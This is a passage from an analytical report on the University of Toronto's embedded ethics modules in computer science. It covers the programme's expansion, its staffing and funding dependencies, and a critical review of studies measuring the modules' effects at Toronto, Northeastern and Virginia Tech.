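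The University of Toronto's *Other Efforts* lists three courses that have used modules from these collaborations. The evolutionary genetics module covers genetic data and the naturalistic fallacy, commonly understood as the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural. For instance, a student who learns that aggression helped some animals to reproduce might conclude that it is acceptable in people. The geovisualization module is about manipulation in maps. A map of unemployment can look alarming or reassuring depending on where the mapmaker starts the darkest colour, even if every number on it is correct. The module for a course on the epidemiology of health and disease covers manipulation in data visualisations.

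The last two are close in subject to the data visualisation module E3I already taught in second-year data science, so the team may have been able to adapt existing work. Genetics probably needed more new material. E3I has also piloted a module in actuarial science.

Some of the modules for other departments will run in 2026–27 under an offshoot, the Philosophical Embedded Ethics Program. The university has published little about it beyond the name, which suggests that philosophers will lead it. A separate programme would make sense, since a computer science department has less reason to pay for ethics teaching in a geography course.

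In *Teaching Ethics in the Era of Data*, Caetano describes a programme that the statistics department developed with philosophers. It has modules in four undergraduate courses, on topics including algorithmic bias, data collection and research on human subjects. *Other Efforts* treats this programme as separate from E3I, but *About Us* includes statistics among the disciplines where E3I was piloting modules in 2023–24. The 1,500 may therefore include students also counted in the statistics programme. The university's Mississauga and Scarborough campuses also have their own efforts.

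To reach other universities, the four leads gave three consecutive online sessions on 28 May 2024, hosted by the Schwartz Reisman Institute. They first gave an overview of E3I, then covered teaching methods, logistics and how to expand a programme, and finally explained how to write a module that fits an existing course. Each session was a talk of 20 to 30 minutes followed by questions. More than 100 people took part, including 88 academics from 64 institutions. Neither the university nor the institute has reported how many of those institutions went on to start a programme. Anyone may adapt the eight published modules for non-commercial use, provided they credit Toronto and share their own version on the same terms.

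The leads won the University of Toronto's Northrop Frye Award in 2024 and were one of five teams to receive a national teaching prize in 2025, according to the Society for Teaching and Learning in Higher Education's *Recipients of the 2025 D2L Innovation Award in Teaching and Learning* (2025). The awards are recognition from colleagues and not evidence of an effect on students.

### What the programme depends on

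As E3I grows, it needs more of philosophers' time, partly for marking. If students wrote one short paragraph for each of the nearly 5,000 enrolments in 2023–24, and each paragraph took three minutes to mark, the marking would take about 250 hours. Computer science teaching assistants could do some of it, but they may be less able than philosophers to explain why an argument about fairness doesn't work.

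Toronto is well placed to find philosophers because it has a doctoral programme in the subject, and its graduate students need teaching work. Many universities have no such programme, but *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from Northeastern University, which had no philosophy doctoral programme. A large supply of graduate students makes embedded ethics easier to run but doesn't seem to be essential.

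Doctoral students also leave. Jovy Chan, who taught for E3I in 2024–25, has since finished a doctorate and moved to Stanford University. Rachel Katz, from the same team, went on to one of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's general graduate fellowships for research. Such departures can spread the method to other places, but they leave Toronto relying on the few people who stay from year to year. Among the philosophers, that mainly means Coyne, whose appointment is also temporary. If the university let it lapse, E3I would keep the slides and worksheets but lose the person who knows best how to teach from them and write new ones.

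Funding is a related risk because most of the known money comes from inside the university. The team is spared from constantly applying for outside grants, but E3I depends on the budgets of a faculty, a department and an institute. A cut by one of them might not end the programme, but it could reduce the number of graduate teachers. Courses would then have to drop their modules or leave the computer science instructor to teach them alone.

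As at Harvard, the programme also needs willing instructors. In 2021 the team said it hoped to involve faculty who had taught the core courses for years. Engels, who hosts the video game module, thinks doing so is worthwhile. He told the university that project courses can push students to concentrate on the finished product, and that the module gave them "an opportunity to pause and reflect on what they were doing and why". But the module suits his subject unusually well, and an instructor who has to cover a fixed syllabus before an exam may be less willing. Required courses also change instructors, so the team may have to persuade a new one to keep a module that the last one welcomed.

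## What studies of the modules found

Harvard judged its embedded ethics pilot mainly by whether students liked it. In every course, more than 80% of students agreed that the sessions were interesting, according to *Embedded EthiCS*. A department needs popular modules to keep instructors giving up class time, but students can enjoy a class without being changed by it. The Toronto team set out to measure whether its modules changed students. Its three evaluations, from 2022, 2023 and 2024, cover a pair of modules in one course, modules in several courses, and what students did afterwards at work.

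### Two modules in one course

In the winter term of 2021, the team taught the two contact-tracing modules in a CS2 course, the second programming course in a computer science degree. Students in a different CS2 course, who had no modules, were the comparison group. According to Somerset, at the start and end of the study both groups answered the same six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them. The team combined the answers into a score of up to 42.

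| Group | Students | Mean score before | Mean score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 | 4.25 |
| Without modules | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 | 0.34 |

The module group gained 3.91 points more than the comparison group. The maximum score on the six questions was 42, which implies up to 7 points per question, so the extra gain was about two-thirds of a point per question. The average score per question rose from 4.7 to 5.4 in the module group and stayed at about 4.7 in the comparison group.

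At the start, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, was between 6 and 7 points in each group. The extra gain was nearly 0.6 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to ahead of about 72% of it. That is a large change for about two hours of class time, some preparation and a little writing.

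It is less certain how much of this change the modules caused, because the team did not assign students to the two courses at random. The course with modules was meant for computer science majors, so the other probably had more students with different plans. Women made up 24% of the module group and 38% of the comparison group, and students who were the first in their families to go to college or university made up 6% and 15%. The two groups started with almost the same scores, but future programmers might have become more interested in the ethics of technology during the term anyway, or because of something else in their course. Still, scores in the comparison group hardly changed, and the modules are the most obvious ethics-related difference between the courses.

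The topic may have helped too. In early 2021 contact tracing was in the news and affected students' own lives, unlike network flow or the deletion of database records. The result is good evidence about these two modules that year, but weaker evidence about the rest of the programme.

A more basic limit is that the score is based on students' ratings of themselves. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions move together and normally ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.86 before the modules and 0.90 after. The six questions therefore probably measure much the same thing, but it could be confidence without skill. Students who have just finished two ethics modules can also guess which answers their instructors hope to see. A test of skill would give students an unfamiliar design, such as a fitness app that shares running routes, and count how many of its problems they found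 without a hint. Somerset lists this kind of assessment as possible future work.

The module group also rated the teaching, giving it an average of 20.20 out of 25, and the team concluded that it had met all four of its teaching goals. No comparison group rated the teaching, so the ratings don't show whether students liked the modules more than they would have liked a good lecture on the same subject.

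### Whether more modules help

In *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied students who had modules in more than one course, because earlier research had looked only at the effect of a single module. They concluded that more modules are not necessarily better and that a modest number over a degree may be enough.

This seems to conflict with a common argument for embedding, that repeated practice turns ethical thinking into a habit. If it does, a third or fourth module should add something. But interest and confidence can level off while skill continues to grow. A student who feels able to discuss privacy after the contact-tracing class may learn a good deal about fairness from the vaccine class two years later and still report the same confidence.

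Scores can also level off because students are already near the top of the scale. If the team used its 42-point scale again, this probably explains only a small part of the leveling off, since the module group's final average in the 2022 study was almost 10 points below the maximum.

Another difficulty is that students partly choose how many modules they get by choosing their courses, and those who take more may have had different attitudes to begin with. Horton and colleagues called for more research on embedded ethics programmes as a whole. Their finding fits E3I's plan of about one module a year, and it would be a poor reason for a department to stop after one module.

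The team also deserves some credit for publishing this result, since a finding that every additional module helps would have been more convenient for people running a growing programme.

### Effects in work placements

McIlraith's case for E3I depends on what graduates do when they write code for a living, and the third paper comes closest to studying that. Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, asked whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own. They also asked whether students on industrial or research placements were better able to recognise ethical issues, and whether those students thought the modules had helped them deal with those issues. The researchers wrote that their results suggest modules "can indeed have this kind of positive impact", and that "further assessment is needed".

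Whether students recognise ethical issues at work is harder to measure than whether they took another ethics course or read something on the subject, which they can report fairly reliably. If an intern working on hospital records reports three ethical problems and one working on a graphics library reports none, the first may be more perceptive or may have a job with more problems in it. A large comparison group would even out such differences, unless students who had taken modules tended to choose different kinds of work.

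Only students who took the modules can say whether they helped, so their answers can't be compared with those of students who didn't. People are also unreliable judges of where their ideas came from. An intern who questions a company's use of personal data might credit a module, even if a news story or a colleague influenced them just as much.

One former intern told the programme, "I opted to include accessibility features out of my own pocket", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. A data engineer handled data more carefully after recognising that it might be personal, and another student reported having the language to express concerns accurately. Malaikah Hussain, who took the contact-tracing module in first year, told the University of Toronto that the modules led her to choose later courses on ethics and computing. During an internship, she organised an event about electronic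 waste disposal and the life cycle of the company's technology.

These accounts describe actions, which confidence scores don't measure. But the university selected them, and they don't show how many other students noticed nothing, or noticed a problem and kept quiet. Incentives are also a problem. The intern paid for accessibility features that the employer hadn't asked for, and a programme can't count on its graduates to pay for ethical design themselves.

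### The university's claims and the continuing study

The university's public statements are stronger than the papers' claims. In April 2024, a few weeks after the team presented the third paper, Horton told the University of Toronto that the team had evidence that students "are better able to identify ethical issues" at work. The university goes further on its page about the programme, stating that the team's assessment "confirms the effectiveness and impact of E3I, both within and beyond the classroom".

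"Confirms" is defensible for the narrow claim that interest and confidence rose after two modules in one course. It is too strong for effects at work, where the published claim is only that the results suggest modules can help. All three papers come from the people who design and teach the modules. This is normal in research on teaching, and the papers appeared at an established conference on computer science education, but an independent evaluation would be more useful than a fourth paper by the same team.

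The team is still collecting data. Its multi-year study follows students over time, surveying them before and after modules to track their attitudes, confidence and skills, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. The surveys include a scale the team designed to measure ethical awareness and self-efficacy, meaning students' confidence that they can handle ethical issues. The researchers compare students who took modules with a control group who did not, both in class and during placements.

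The study has contributed to several of the team's publications. Horton's University of Toronto page, *Diane Horton*, lists the study as current and includes her teaching for 2025–26, but the most recent evaluation of E3I among her selected publications is the 2024 paper. The team presented a poster about the programme at a teaching conference in Saskatoon in June 2025. No new results on students' learning appear to have followed.

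E3I's growth makes the rest of the study harder, because if every computer science student takes a module each year, the department will soon have no students left for a control group. The expansion into other departments offers a way round this. A geography or actuarial science course with two sections could teach a new module to one section in the autumn and the other in the winter, with the order decided by coin toss. Both sections would get the module, and the autumn results would allow a fair comparison between students who had taken it and students who had not.

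### Northeastern's attitude survey

Other universities have evaluated similar modules and found broadly similar gains. At Northeastern University in Boston, philosophers taught modules lasting no more than two class periods in five computing courses in the autumn of 2021. The researchers registered their hypotheses and their rules for excluding data in advance, which limits the temptation to search for a positive result. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* reports that 189 of the 416 students gave usable answers both before and after the modules. Students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

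| Statement, shortened | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to work with experts from many disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
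| Before university, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

The modules were meant to increase agreement with the first, second and fourth statements and reduce agreement with the third. The last statement was a check, because an ethics class can't change how sure students were before university. Answers to it should have stayed the same, but they rose as much as the answers about moral implications and slightly more than those about other disciplines. After the researchers allowed for this rise, only the changes on values in design and on the law remained statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce.

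The changes were small partly because many students already held the views the modules encouraged. Before the first class, 64% strongly agreed that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice, so their answers could not go any higher. The survey also had no comparison group, so other events during the term could have contributed to the changes.

Students were more positive when asked directly what the modules had done for them. Average agreement was 4.13 that their ability to notice ethical implications had improved, and 4.03 that they felt motivated to address ethical concerns in their careers. To check whether students were just being polite, the researchers also asked if the modules had made them better programmers, and average agreement was 2.58. This rules out the possibility that students simply agreed with everything, but they may still have wanted to please the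 instructor while recognizing that an ethics class doesn't teach programming.

Northeastern's modules openly teach that technology is never neutral and that the law doesn't settle moral questions, and its survey also checked whether students came to agree. Both positions are reasonable, but a gain on such questions shows that students accepted a conclusion, not that they reason better. Toronto's E3I tries to avoid teaching conclusions and promises to teach students how to think, so it needs a test of reasoning, which questions about confidence don't provide.

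At Northeastern, two permanent teachers ran the modules, which took about as much work as one course a term, often with little help from the computer science instructors. The researchers took their results to suggest that close involvement by those instructors, which Harvard's team had called crucial, is useful but not essential. The study didn't compare modules with and without such involvement, so it shows only that a programme can get some positive results with a small staff.

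### Virginia Tech's three courses

Virginia Tech tried a version that relies on assignments and doesn't need a philosopher in the classroom. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), in *Embedded Ethics in CS*, surveyed students in three courses at the start and end of spring 2024. Second-year students wrote three online discussion posts on subjects such as who owns music made with generative AI. Third-year students wrote four reports on readings, including one on the carbon footprint of inefficient algorithms and one on discrimination in priority queues. A priority queue stores data so that the most urgent item comes out first, and an organ donation system might use one. Students in a final-year software project answered questions about the ethics of their own designs.

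| Course | Students who answered both surveys | Where ratings rose significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Second year | 444 of 570 | Knowing how ethical issues arise in a career; raising issues; reasoning about them; defending a position |
| Third year | 121 of 146 | Importance of learning about ethics; knowing how issues arise in a career; reasoning about them; defending a position |
| Final-year project | 38 of 39 | Knowing how ethical issues arise in a career |

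Across six questions in three courses, nine of the 18 comparisons showed a significant rise. Chance alone would produce about one, so something changed during the term, but without a comparison group, the change can't all be attributed to the assignments. The third-year result is the most relevant to Toronto. Those students became more confident about reasoning through an issue and defending a view, but not significantly more confident about identifying and raising one, which is E3I's central aim. Their average confidence in doing so did rise, and with 121 students the survey could have missed a small effect. Another possible explanation is that students get little practice at finding an issue when an assigned reading always provides it.

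Farghally and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak result in the final-year course. Only 38 students responded, and they did no separate ethical writing. They had already taken a required course on professional responsibility, so they may have had less to gain. Farghally and colleagues suggest that the required course had an effect of its own, which would support teaching ethics separately.

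Students were also less enthusiastic than at Harvard. Only half of those in the second- and third-year courses wanted similar assignments in other classes, which the paper attributes to the extra work. Students may also prefer E3I's class discussions, with a small task afterwards, to writing four reports.

Some older evidence favours separate teaching. InterNICHE's *Studies Database* includes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 26 evaluations of ethics programmes in the sciences. The overall effect was modest. The more successful programmes tended to use cases, as E3I does, and to be separate seminars rather than parts of existing courses. This should slightly concern supporters of embedding, but seminars and embedded units can differ in length, content and students, and the analysis did not compare modules like Toronto's with a full course in computing ethics.

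### Tests that go beyond confidence

A few researchers have looked at how students handle ethical problems rather than how they feel about them. In *Principles Matter*, Petelka, Finn and colleagues (2022) studied ethics teaching built into a computer security course. They found many benefits but concluded that a single course can't give students enough support to decide between the two sides of an ethical dilemma. E3I's stakeholder exercises don't give them enough support to do this either.

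The most useful model for a future test is a psychology study, *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025). It compared 67 students who had taken a one-term course on technology ethics with 315 similar students who had not. Each student imagined developing four products, such as facial recognition software. The first two descriptions mentioned no ethical concerns, and the last two spelled them out. Before any question mentioned ethics, students wrote down what they thought a developer should consider. They later rated how much each situation involved moral issues.

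The ethics students gave higher ratings, 5.77 versus 5.20 on a 7-point scale, and used words such as "fairness" and "bias" more often in their own answers. But the researchers could not show that the course had made students better at anticipating harms that nobody had pointed out to them. The study had only 67 ethics students, which may have been too few to detect an improvement. The students had also chosen the course, and too few completed a survey at the start for the researchers to measure change over the term.

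The ethics students were no more confident than the others in their ability to make decisions about the products. They thought the long-term consequences were harder to predict, and they said they would look for more information and more varied opinions before deciding. Toronto's main measure in E3I is whether students feel confident enough to raise an issue, and a good programme could increase that confidence without making students more confident about the right decision. But if learning about ethics makes people more aware of what they don't know, a rising confidence score doesn't clearly show progress.

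This was a full course, so its results don't apply directly to a few hours of modules. E3I could still use the method by adding one or two product descriptions, without any ethical label, to the surveys it already runs. It would be harder to test how students behave at work. Foster-Hanson and colleagues ask whether students who say they would put society's goals first will still do so as "employees with bills to pay". Researchers would need workplace evidence besides the students' own accounts, such as supervisors' reports or a record of the concerns that interns raised and how those concerns were handled.
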